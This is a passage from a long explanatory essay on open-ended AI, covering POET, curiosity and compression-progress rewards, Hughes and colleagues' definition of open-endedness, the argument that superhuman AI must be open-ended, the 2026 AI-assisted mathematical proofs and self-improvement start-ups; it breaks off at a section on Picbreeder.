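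The general ranking measure made it possible to use a much richer generator of courses, because without it there would have been no obvious way to tell how different two of the generated landscapes were. In this generator, a small neural network takes each horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The networks start out simple, producing flat or sloping ground, and gain new parts by mutation. In principle, they can describe any landscape.

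The paper also introduced a measure of whether a run is still producing anything new. It counts the courses that an agent eventually solved and that were neither too hard nor too easy when created, judged against every agent from the run up to that point. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it rose almost steadily for all 60,000, slowing slightly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to learn.

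Wang and colleagues also compared POET with other training methods on 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs. These were two methods of direct training and a curriculum that changed the ground from flat to its final shape in steps of 2%. They solved some of the early courses but did much worse than POET on the middle and late ones, and direct training solved none of the late ones.

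A rising count shows that the program is still generating new problems that its agents can learn to solve, but not that a person would care about them. A new patch of broken ground may well look much like the last one. To answer the worry that POET is just wandering, the researchers point to what the agents learned, such as crossing extremely jagged ground and bracing for a landing after a long fall. These skills are impressive, but a person has to make that judgment. The researchers also concede that a world made of obstacle courses will eventually run out of new ones that a robot could physically cross.

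### Separate tasks with occasional migration

Some more recent work comes closer to natural evolution by letting reproduction itself emerge. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), small computer programs evolve the ability to copy themselves, so the researchers don't have to write a copying rule. The environment also rewards programs for solving tasks. Populations that evolved in isolation on one complex task consistently failed, even with rewards for partial progress. Programs that could compute complex polynomials appeared reliably only when the researchers divided the population among different tasks and allowed occasional migration between them. Solutions to simpler tasks then served as stepping stones, as jumping over stumps did for POET's crouching walker.

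The study also found that self-copying programs could reach the same solutions by a wider range of evolutionary paths than programs with built-in reproduction. This supports the idea that a survival test can drive discovery, but the tasks still gave evolution a direction. Other researchers have tried to overcome the limits of obstacle courses by having language models write new environments as code.

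### Does evolution show that no sense of interest is needed?

Brant and Stanley observe that nature's one simple constraint, surviving long enough to reproduce, has led to more complexity and diversity than any algorithm has. One could argue from this that open-ended machines don't need a human sense of what is interesting, since evolution is open-ended without one and machines could do what evolution did.

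The first two premises are fairly secure, since life diversified for billions of years before there were people to judge the results. Soros and Stanley do consider animals' choices essential, as when a peahen picks a mate or a giraffe heads for a tree, but these animals aren't choosing what evolution should explore next.

The third premise is much weaker, partly because life on Earth is the only known case. Technology, science and art are open-ended too, but they can't support the argument because people drive them by pursuing what interests them. A single case proves that something is possible, but it is little evidence of how likely it is. Observers exist only where evolution got as far as intelligent life, so they would find a success in their own past even if almost every such process stalls early. Simulated worlds are the nearest thing to further cases, and most of them have stalled.

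Systems like POET may need more time. An Enhanced POET run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or roughly 25 years of work for a single core. Evolution had billions of years, with organisms living and dying all over the planet at once. If a machine needs anything like those resources to manage without a sense of interest, then having one is a useful shortcut, even if it isn't necessary.

But time is probably not the only thing missing, as Soros and Stanley also suspected. The original POET levelled off a third of the way through its run because its list of obstacles offered too few new combinations, and running it for another year would have produced more of the same. POET started producing new kinds of courses again after people designed a richer space of courses and a measure that could handle them.

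People also decided that the robot would have two legs, that its world would be ground to cross, and that moving forward would earn points. POET is therefore weak evidence that machines can do without human judgement, because much of that judgement went in before the program started. Someone who accepts the argument from evolution could reply that nature also had a fixed starting point, in the laws of physics and chemistry, and nobody chose those for being interesting. I think that reply is right that human judgement isn't needed in principle. In practice, though, most sets of rules that a programmer might write would probably lead nowhere. Researchers will try a few and continue with the worlds that look promising, so their sense of interest selects the world even if it plays no part once the program is running.

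People's judgement enters again when they look at what evolution has made. Anyone who cites birds and human intelligence as proof of evolution's creativity has picked them out of a history in which most organisms were microbes. This doesn't refute the argument, since people's admiration came millions of years too late to affect how birds evolved. But the need to pick matters to anyone who wants to build such a process and use the results. Evolution produced the malaria parasite and the orchid by the same test, and the owners of a machine that kept everything able to survive would have to sort through the output themselves.

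## Curiosity and compression, which favour what the learner can still learn

POET keeps a new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for its agents, so it might reject a course early in a run but accept it later. Other researchers use the learner's own state as the only criterion. They call this intrinsic motivation because the agent is rewarded for something in its own experience, such as surprise or improvement, whether or not this brings it closer to a goal somebody has set.

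### From rarity to learning progress

The simplest criterion is *rarity*. The agent counts its visits to each situation and earns more where the count is low. One common formula is

reward = 1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to situation s. The fourth visit earns half as much as the first, and the hundredth earns a tenth. This works well in a small maze, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that learning stagnates once the agent encounters every reachable situation equally often. A large world has the opposite problem. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count is one, and someone has to decide which images to treat as the same. Novelty search has the same difficulty with its behaviour descriptor.

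*Prediction error* replaces the count with a model that tries to predict what will happen next. The reward is the distance between the prediction and the outcome:

reward = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖

A curious robot that has watched a hundred doors open will get little reward from watching another, even if that door is new to it. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes curious systems from 1990 that worked this way, on the optimistic assumption that a model will improve wherever its error is high.

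Static on a television breaks that assumption, because the error never falls and the agent keeps watching. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. The agents learned to reach the maze's reward much more slowly with the television there, although some reached it consistently after enough training. The paper adds that an orderly process can cause the same problem if the learner is too weak to predict it or can't see enough of what is going on. For example, a network too small to learn chess couldn't predict a grandmaster's moves.

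One remedy is to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails when the agent has a remote control, because its actions then change the picture. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes how an agent that isn't distracted by a screen flipping between a few preset images might still watch forever if the images were always new.

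*Information gain* rewards a change in the agent's beliefs. The agent gives each hypothesis h about the world a probability, and after an observation x it earns

reward = Σ P(h | x) × log₂ [P(h | x) / P(h)]

added up over all the hypotheses and measured in bits. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. It flips the coin and sees tails. The probability that the coin is fair rises from 0.5 to 1, so the agent earns log₂(1/0.5), or one bit. It still can't predict the next flip, but no further flip will change its beliefs, so the reward is now zero. Static stops earning reward in the same way once the agent is sure that it is static.

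This method is limited because the agent can only discover what is already among its hypotheses. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π, which looks random to a simple statistical learner although a short program can compute every digit. Moreover, neural networks don't usually keep an explicit list of hypotheses.

*Learning progress* doesn't require one. The agent earns the amount by which its error falls after it has learned from an experience:

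reward = error before learning − error after learning

Schmidhuber dates this idea to 1991, four years before the version based on information gain. Noise should earn little reward, because studying it doesn't improve later predictions. But Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, point out that improvement on a single experience is an unreliable measure of learning. After training on one frame of static, the model may predict that frame better even though it has learned nothing about the next one.

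Bhaskara and Wang's solution is to train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose the agent's error is 10 on static, where it can't improve, and 6 on a door that it could learn to predict with an error of 1. A reward equal to prediction error would be higher for the static. If the critic's estimates are accurate, subtracting them from the errors leaves a reward of 0 for the static and 5 for the door. In a small grid world with both random and learnable events, this method produced a more accurate model, and produced it sooner, than rewards based on visit counts or prediction error. Bhaskara and Wang kept the world simple so that only the reward could explain the difference, so the experiment doesn't show how well a critic would work in a richer one.

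Learning progress also depends on someone's choice of what to measure, and it doesn't include how much the learner has to store. A network with enough memory could reduce its error on a recording of static to zero by memorising every frame, and this would count as enormous progress.

### Counting the bits saved

*Compression progress* closes that loophole by including the size of the learner's model in the calculation:

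total = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data, given the model

reward = total before learning − total after learning

Newton's law of gravity is Schmidhuber's example of a large saving. It takes few symbols to write down, but anyone who knows it can record the paths of falling apples, and much else, in far fewer bits.

A learner might see three strings of 1,000 bits each. The first is random, the second follows a rule the learner already knows, and the third follows a rule the learner has yet to discover.

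| String | Bits needed before study | Bits needed after study | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Known rule | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Undiscovered rule | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

Memorising the random string saves nothing, because it adds to the model the same 1,000 bits that it removes from the data. The string with a known rule takes only 20 bits, which specify the rule and the starting point, and the learner has nothing more to find. Compressing the third string saves 850 bits. After that, the third string is as uninteresting as the second, unless a still shorter description exists.

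Schmidhuber concludes that a dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring because neither allows further compression. In his theory, interest also depends on the observer. Someone choosing a song should avoid both one they have just heard ten times and one so unfamiliar that they can't find any pattern in it. Schmidhuber extends this account to art, science and jokes, but the evidence for these wider claims was mostly anecdotal. He proposes experiments to test whether people enjoy things most when their predictions are improving fastest.

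But a machine has to choose what to study beforehand, when the random string and the string with an undiscovered rule both take 1,000 bits. Even after studying them, it can't be certain that the first is random, because there is no general method for finding the shortest description of a string.

### Forecasting the next breakthrough

Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interest as a forecast of future compression progress. They see several obstacles to the natural approach of training a model to make this forecast. What is interesting changes as the learner improves. Each training example for the forecaster may require a full round of training the learner, and it is hard to tell which items in that round produced the gain. They also doubt that today's language models can make this forecast for a different kind of learner. So they ask how much a learner can infer from its record of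 past progress alone.

They represent this record as a curve, the complexity-runtime profile. For a string x and a time limit of r steps, the curve gives the length of the shortest program that prints x within the limit. When the limit is very short, the program has to contain the whole string, which takes about 1,000 bits for each string in the table. With more time, a shorter program may be able to compute the string from a rule, in which case the curve drops. For the string with the undiscovered rule, the curve stays near 1,000 bits until the limit is long enough for the rule to work, then falls to 150. The learner has seen the curve only up to its current limit and must guess whether it drops again at longer ones.

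In practice the learner already has a store of knowledge, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber add each new item to that store before drawing the curve. The new item may contain a pattern of its own, or it may reveal a connection that shortens the description of what the learner already knew. They consider the second case the most interesting.

Their main result is that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the distance from the last one. It comes from counting strings. Suppose the best description so far takes k bits, of which m describe a rule and the remaining k − m describe details with no pattern. Each of those details could be 0 or 1, so about 2^(k−m) strings fit this record and have nothing more to reveal. Suppose the learner has also checked every rule of up to t bits without finding a better one. A string that still has a breakthrough to come must then have a rule of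 at least t bits, which leaves fewer than k − t bits for details, so there are only about 2^(k−t) such strings. Dividing the second number by the first gives

chance of another breakthrough ≈ 2^−(t−m)

The chance is roughly one in a thousand after 10 bits without progress and one in a million after 20. These figures leave out a correction that depends on the length of the string and can be large for small gaps.

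The gap is measured in the length of the rules examined. Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert it to running time using the Busy Beaver function, which gives the greatest number of steps that a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theorem are far beyond any real machine.

The theorem still suggests a simple policy of continuing with whatever produced the most recent insight. The number and size of earlier breakthroughs hardly affect the forecast. This is surprising because many existing methods rely mainly on the size of the latest improvement.

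The forecast also depends on the prior, the assumption about which strings the world is likely to produce. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare priors by imagining a monkey at a keyboard. Under the length prior, the monkey types the string itself. Under the algorithmic prior, it types a program that prints the string, so strings with short programs are more likely. The chance of a breakthrough falls exponentially under both priors, but if k − t is 100 bits, another breakthrough is about 99 times as likely under the algorithmic prior, and the expected progress is about 2,475 times as large. A speed prior, which also penalises slow programs, predicts almost no further progress, on the assumption that a quick rule would already have been found.

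Mathematics alone can't determine which prior fits a particular world. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare knowledge of a subject to a choice of prior. For example, a learner that recognises a string as a mathematical proof has reason to expect many more discoveries than one that sees only a sequence of bits. Experience, either the machine's own or people's, can therefore improve the forecast.

To see whether the result holds at realistic running times, the researchers ran every program up to a certain length in three simple systems, each of which can in principle perform any computation. In a 2-tag system, a program repeatedly removes two symbols from the front of a string and adds others to the end. Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells according to each cell's neighbours. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight instructions. They ran about 120 million programs in the 2-tag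 system, 34 million in Rule 110 and 2.3 billion in Brainfuck, each for up to 100,000 steps, and recorded which programs produced the same output.

In all three systems, the longer an output had gone without a shorter description, the less compression progress remained on average. Under the speed prior, the outlook for further progress was better than the theory had predicted, especially for Rule 110. These results are good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to impossible running times. But the Brainfuck programs had at most 11 instructions, and the researchers found the breakthroughs by exhaustive search. A neural network will miss many of them, so its lack of recent progress may be due to poor search rather than a lack of anything left to find.

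Herrmann and Schmidhuber also suspect that some subjects don't follow the rule. In biology or the study of the weather, each discovery seems to raise more puzzles, so a long history of progress should count for more than the date of the latest advance. They leave open what a world must be like for this to happen.

### Children, adults and agents in the same game

People also explore without external rewards. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether criteria of this kind can explain how they do it. They compared 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and several types of artificial agent in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. Players gather food and materials, fight monsters and make tools. Some discoveries depend on others. For example, players need wood to make the pickaxe they use to mine coal.

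The people played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no visible score. Children took just over 1,300 actions on average and adults just over 2,700, while each trained agent had a million actions. One type of agent earned rewards for reaching a wide variety of situations, and another for reaching unfamiliar ones. For comparison, the researchers trained a third type directly on the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe, and included a fourth that acted at random.

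Adults did better than both types of curious agent on all five measures of exploration. Children did about as well as the agents rewarded for unfamiliar situations, and covered more of the map. The agents trained on milestones reached as many per game, on average, as the adults did, which suggests that the curious agents did worse because of their rewards and not because of the training method.

Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities for every player. *Entropy* measures how evenly a player's time is spread over different situations:

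entropy = −Σ p(s) × log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of time spent in situation s. For *information gain*, they added up log(1 + N), where N is the number of times the player had tried an action in a given situation, and averaged the increase over the player's actions. Trying something for the first time adds 0.69 to the sum, while an eleventh attempt adds only 0.09.

*Empowerment* measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of action can convey about the outcome. If an agent has four actions with four different and predictable results, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If every button on a remote control produces the same random static, empowerment is zero, so an agent seeking empowerment has no reason to keep pressing them.

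Adults who reached more milestones tended to score higher on all three quantities. Among children, the link was clear for entropy and empowerment but not for information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children try many actions that have no effect, perhaps because they know less about what is likely to work. The link with information gain in adults is not very secure, since a 2025 preprint of the study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, reported no significant link at any age.

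Entropy rose quickly at the start of play and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. The researchers therefore propose that agents might seek variety first and control later. They didn't test this. They also didn't train any agent to seek empowerment, because calculating it on that scale would have taken too much computation.

The correlations don't establish what motivated the players. Total empowerment is a sum over all situations, and situations a player hasn't tried contribute little, so players who get further in the game will tend to score higher whatever their motive. The measure of information gain depends only on counts, which makes it closer to a measure of rarity than of change in belief. The study therefore doesn't show whether people seek learning progress or compression progress.

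The researchers also used their own judgement to decide which details to include when describing each situation. They recorded what the player was facing and carrying, and any improvement in health or supplies, but ignored details such as the exact positions of trees. By this measure, the agents trained to seek entropy achieved less of it than the other trained agents. Their reward was based on a much more detailed view of the game, which Lidayan and colleagues suspect led them to pursue meaningless variations, much like an agent watching a noisy TV.

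Adults also began with years of experience, while the agents started from nothing. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) compares adults with language models, which have learned a great deal from human text. Both tested objects to find out which ones activated a machine, sometimes only in combination. Some of the best models identified the rule almost as accurately as adults did, but often explored less efficiently. Prior knowledge therefore doesn't seem to account for the whole difference, at least in this task.

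### Endless progress on dull tasks

The agent that keeps rearranging silverware seems to be a problem for any criterion based on learning, because it can make learning progress forever. A defender of compression progress can reply that the agent soon stops improving its compression. After a few hundred arrangements, it should have a general method for putting a fork wherever it needs to go. It then needs only the positions of the pieces to describe the next arrangement, and if someone chose these at random, there is no further pattern to find.

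The reply works for an ideal learner that remembers everything. A real network may forget old arrangements while it practises new ones, and could earn rewards for learning them again. Bhaskara and Wang note that the usual curiosity rewards don't discourage this forgetting, because they depend only on the agent's current experience.

The reply also fails for dull tasks that don't repeat themselves. A machine might make up an arbitrary rule every day and use it to write a string of 1,000 bits. A learner that works out each rule might save 850 bits a day for as long as the machine runs, though nobody would have any use for the results. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with predicting the future and solving other problems. That is reasonable for gravity, which affects almost everything, but yesterday's rule doesn't help the learner work out today's. In OMNI,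 Zhang and colleagues add a language model's judgement to learning progress, partly to exclude tasks that are learnable but pointless.

In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) propose that something is interesting if it expands what an agent can build from its stock of reusable parts. This criterion might exclude the made-up rules without relying on a person's or a language model's judgment. The parts include basic operations, such as comparing two things or retrieving the closest match, and the agent combines them by sequencing them, repeating them or choosing between them. A discovery can add a new part or a new way of combining existing ones. Learning to sort a list would count as interesting because sorting is useful in many other tasks, whereas a rule that applies to a single string would add almost nothing.

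This is a proposal with case studies, and Momennejad and Raileanu haven't yet built an agent that uses it to choose tasks. The proposal also needs a more precise account of what counts as an expansion. A few simple operations, combined with repetition and branching, can perform any computation, so an agent that has them can already build everything in principle. A new part can only make some things easier to reach, and how valuable that is depends on which tasks the agent will face.

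## The definition by novelty and learnability, and the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended

A program can use criteria such as novelty and learning progress to decide what to try next, but an observer can't use them to tell whether the program is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues offer a definition for the observer that combines novelty and learnability. They judge both by how well the observer can predict what the system will produce. They also argue that an artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning a system that outdoes people at a wide range of tasks, would have to be open-ended.

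### The definition

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts predicts a later one, number T, and a loss function measures how wrong the prediction is. Write ℓ(t, T) for this loss and E for its average over anything random in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

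learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty requires that if the observer stops learning at time t, every artifact after t is eventually followed by one that is harder for them to predict. Learnability requires that the more the observer sees of what came before a given artifact, the better they predict it.

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still. But studying each body of work makes the next one easier to predict.

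A television showing static fails the novelty condition, because its later frames are no harder to predict than its earlier ones. Constantly switching to new, unrelated channels produces novelty but not learnability, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The machine that makes up an arbitrary rule every day also fails the learnability condition, so this definition excludes one kind of dull task that compression progress would reward.

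### How interest enters the definition

Interest enters the definition only through the observer's choice of loss function, which determines what counts as a mistake. The research student probably doesn't care which font a paper uses but cares a great deal about a new method that works, so a loss function for this student would ignore wrong guesses about the font and penalise wrong guesses about the method. A typographer might do the opposite and reach a different verdict on the same papers.

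Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to fix the loss function in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore what the system produced, make up more rewarding artifacts, and call the system open-ended because of those.

The observer's abilities also matter. In the aircraft example, the designs fail the learnability condition for the mouse and the novelty condition for the alien, and meet both only for the engineering student.

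Memory also limits open-endedness. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will find them new and learnable for a long time, but will eventually start to forget the early ones. A reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule, so having read more articles no longer helps. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time.

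### AlphaGo, AdA and foundation models

AlphaGo, a program that improved at the board game Go by playing against itself, is open-ended by this definition if the observer is a human expert and the artifacts are the successive versions of the program. It found winning moves that professionals would rarely have played. Experts who studied those moves got better at playing against it, but later versions still beat them. The late versions are too strange for an average player to learn from, and an oracle that already knew perfect play would never see anything new.

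AlphaGo also had a fixed objective, which was to win. The definition allows objectives, which separates it from the novelty search tradition. But Go has fixed rules and a finite number of positions, so the program could not keep finding better strategies forever.

AdA, an agent that learned to play many games in a simulated three-dimensional world, had 25 billion possible tasks, and its training program favoured those from which it could learn most. A person watching would have seen it gain one new ability after another, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA open-ended with a time horizon of about a month. They expect a larger network and a richer set of tasks to extend that horizon.

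Hughes and colleagues argue that the foundation models of 2024 are not open-ended. Such a model learns from a fixed collection of data, so an observer who could model the same data would eventually find nothing new in its output. The model may still seem open-ended to most people, because nobody can remember enough of what people have written. They allow that models could overcome this limit in two ways. Developers retrain models on new data, including conversations with users, and a model can recombine ideas within a single long session if something outside it checks which combinations are valid.

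### A random walk also qualifies

These verdicts are mostly sensible, but the definition also admits some very dull processes. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and moves a counter one step up for heads and one step down for tails. The artifacts are the counter's positions, and the loss is the square of the error. Future steps cancel out on average, so the best prediction of any later position is the current one. Each step still to come adds 1 to the expected squared error, which gives

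E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

| Positions seen | Expected error for position 100 | Expected error for position 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 190 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 90 | 10 | 110 |

The error grows along each row, so the counter is novel, and shrinks down each column, so it is learnable. Both hold for every choice of t and T, so the counter is open-ended with no time limit.

The problem is that the observer never learns anything general. Someone who sees only the latest position can predict the next ones as well as someone with a complete record. A longer history helps only because its last entry is closer to the position being predicted. The student reading physics papers gains ideas that carry over to new problems, but the definition doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it measures only the fall in prediction error.

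Hughes and colleagues could reply that the observer has chosen the wrong loss function. If the observer predicts each step instead of each position, the best guess is always zero and the expected squared error is always 1. This error doesn't grow with T or shrink with t, so the walk fails both conditions. And someone who has bet money on the counter's position has a reason to care about it, so perhaps the verdict should depend on the observer.

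This reply is consistent, but it leaves a lot to the observer's choice of loss. The observer has to make that choice before knowing anything about the system, and squared error is an ordinary choice for a sequence of numbers. To be sure of excluding every dull process, the observer would need a loss function that already captured what is interesting, and nobody has one. The definition usefully shows that a judgement of interest has to enter through the loss, but it doesn't supply that judgement.

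Two suggestions in the paper's appendices might help. One is to subtract the part of the error that no observer could avoid. All of the error in predicting a fair coin is unavoidable, so nothing would remain to count as novel. But the observer would have to know which errors are unavoidable. If the digits of π moved the counter, up for even and down for odd, the errors would be avoidable, but an observer could easily mistake them for unavoidable ones.

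The other suggestion relaxes learnability, so that a longer history may make a prediction worse as long as this is unlikely. The random walk passes the strict condition but fails this one, at least if the test uses the error in each run instead of the average, because one more toss can take the counter further from its eventual position as often as half the time. But reading one more paper can also worsen a student's guess about the next, so the relaxed condition might exclude some good research along with the random walk.

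### Measuring improvement instead of surprise

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, from June 2026, makes the related objection that an agent may keep producing new, learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. It therefore replaces the observer's loss with a reward that the agent tries to increase.

The setting is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and the average reward for each action depends on hidden facts about the environment. The bit-equivalent of a level of reward ρ is the least information about those facts that an agent needs in order to choose actions earning ρ on average:

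B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the average reward is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the hidden facts, A for the chosen action, and I for the amount of information the action carries about the facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the time so far, grows in proportion to time. The agent must keep learning to keep improving.

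Eight slot machines can't meet this condition, because identifying the best one takes at most three bits, however much it pays. An infinite number of machines isn't enough either if they are unrelated, because after a thousand pulls an agent has tried at most a thousand machines, and identifying one of those takes about ten bits.

The paper constructs an environment that does qualify. It consists of an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The values average −1, and only about one in six is positive. On each turn, the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. Turning on switches at random loses points, so the agent has to find the positive ones, and there are always more to find. A standard method that considers every switch at once turns on far too many. Another that considers only the first hundred soon has nothing left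 to learn. The agent that succeeds starts with a short stretch of the row and gradually extends it.

The coin-tossing walk is not open-ended by this standard. An agent that bets on a fair coin earns the same on average whatever it has seen, so it has nothing useful to learn. But most people would find the endless row of switches about as dull as the coin. The reward guarantees that the agent improves at something, but somebody still has to decide whether that is worth improving at, just as somebody had to choose the loss. The theory also covers only environments that the agent's actions don't change, so it can't yet describe a process like evolution, in which trees make giraffes possible.

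### The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues' case for the importance of open-endedness has four steps.

1. An artificial superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level that no person can match.
2. People keep making new knowledge and technology, so a system that outdoes them must be able to do this too.
3. Training on a fixed body of human data is unlikely to produce this ability.
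4. The system must therefore generate new data and select what to learn from.

The argument depends on what a "wide range" includes. Many people would call a system superhuman if it surpassed humans at medicine, engineering and mathematics, even if humans still chose which diseases to study and which theorems to look for. A system could also make new knowledge without doing so endlessly. A machine that made important discoveries for twenty years and then stopped would be open-ended only for a limited time, although it might have done more than any scientist.

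Hughes and colleagues concede that any superhuman system will have learned from a body of data that someone could in principle have collected beforehand. But they think nobody could do this efficiently, because what a learner should study next depends on what it has already found. People also rarely write down how their ideas developed, so the published record contains few complete accounts of how discoveries were made. Hughes and colleagues instead take the scientific method as their model. A system would form a hypothesis, test it against some source of evidence, and add the result to its knowledge.

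AI companies have since moved some way in this direction. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a large industry that sells them practice environments. An expert in a field such as buying companies with borrowed money designs a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. The AI companies buy thousands of these environments and train their models in them.

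The models' attempts are new data, so this goes beyond a fixed body of human text. But the experts and the buyers choose the tasks. Generating data and choosing what to work on are therefore separate abilities, though the argument treats them as one. A company can generate data on a very large scale while people still choose what to work on.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues could still cite narrow areas, such as planning, where foundation models struggled to find solutions that were both new and correct. Mathematics has since provided a much harder test of what AI can do on problems it did not choose.

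In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, although OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about who deserves credit for the method.

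OpenAI's October release covered many more problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted its results into 372 groups. OpenAI says in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) that almost all of them came from a single agent working from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Only about a fifth are counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs. On average, each result took about as much computation as three hours of the company's ordinary paid service.

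People had posed these problems. Riemann stated the hypothesis, mathematicians had spent decades on the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI supplied the list of 4,000. People also pose the open problems used to test AI. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of problems that working mathematicians proposed, and an editorial board required each one to be at least "moderately interesting".

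These results could mean that open-endedness is unnecessary. The systems did what no mathematician had managed, without having to decide what was worth proving. People have a great many unsolved problems, and a machine that could solve most of them would change the world without ever thinking of a new one. This is a serious objection to the claim that a superhuman system must choose its own tasks, but a much weaker one to the claim that it must generate its own data, because the models may have needed a great deal of practice on new problems to get these results.

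The other reading is that the systems still lack the ability to choose problems. Somebody had to think of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could try to prove it, and mathematicians have judged it important for so long partly because many other results depend on it. A model with a list of 4,000 problems can stop when it reaches the end. If it solves good problems faster than people can think of them, finding good problems becomes the slow part of mathematics, and a system that can't find them will have to wait for people to do it.

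The two readings are more similar than they seem, because a long proof also requires choosing which intermediate results to try, and most of the possible ones don't help. Claude must have made many of these choices well. But the theorem it was trying to prove gave it a direction and a test of success, much as winning did for AlphaGo, while a mathematician looking for a new subject to work on has no such direction or test.

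The proofs therefore support a narrower claim than the one Hughes and colleagues make. A system can be superhuman at solving problems without being open-ended, at least in mathematics, but it can't take over all of research unless it can also find problems worth solving. Whether a system must be able to do all of research to count as "superhuman" depends partly on how the word is used.

The October results also test learnability for a human observer. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value, but they first have to study the papers. If AI produces proofs faster than anyone can absorb them, the results may continue to be new to people without making later ones easier to follow. The process would then no longer be open-ended for us under Hughes and colleagues'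 definition, even if another AI could learn from it.

### A company built on the idea

Some of the people behind this research have founded a company to test it. Jeff Clune, who worked on POET and OMNI, says in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* names Tim Rocktäschel, one of Hughes's co-authors, as another founder. It quotes the company's announcement that the fastest route to superintelligence is AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". On its website, Recursive describes biological and cultural evolution as processes that build an archive of "interestingly different discoveries".

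The company plans to begin with AI research and then move on to other sciences. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in the company's first public results, its system set new records on three benchmarks, including one on which people had been competing for two years. The company's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* explains that it chose these benchmarks partly for their clear metrics and quick feedback. People had therefore decided in advance what would count as an improvement, though the system may use open-ended methods to search for improvements.

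Starting with a clear metric is reasonable because it lets researchers tell whether the system works. But it also means the results are evidence about solving problems, not yet about choosing them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same criticism of most tests of automated research, which reward agents for progress that is easy to verify. In much real research, it can take a long time to find out whether an idea was good. Wen (2026) surveys the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at finding more. Wen finds no evidence yet of unrestricted self-improvement and lists the quality of feedback among the main obstacles.

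## Picbreeder, where people chose without a goal, and its replay with AI models

Unlike Recursive's benchmarks, the website Picbreeder, which ran from 2007 until about 2016, had no metric. Its visitors still found skulls, butterflies and cars among a vast number of meaningless patterns. Researchers later tried to reach some of the same pictures by using them as targets. In 2026 another team replaced the visitors with AI models to see how well the models would choose.

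### How visitors bred pictures

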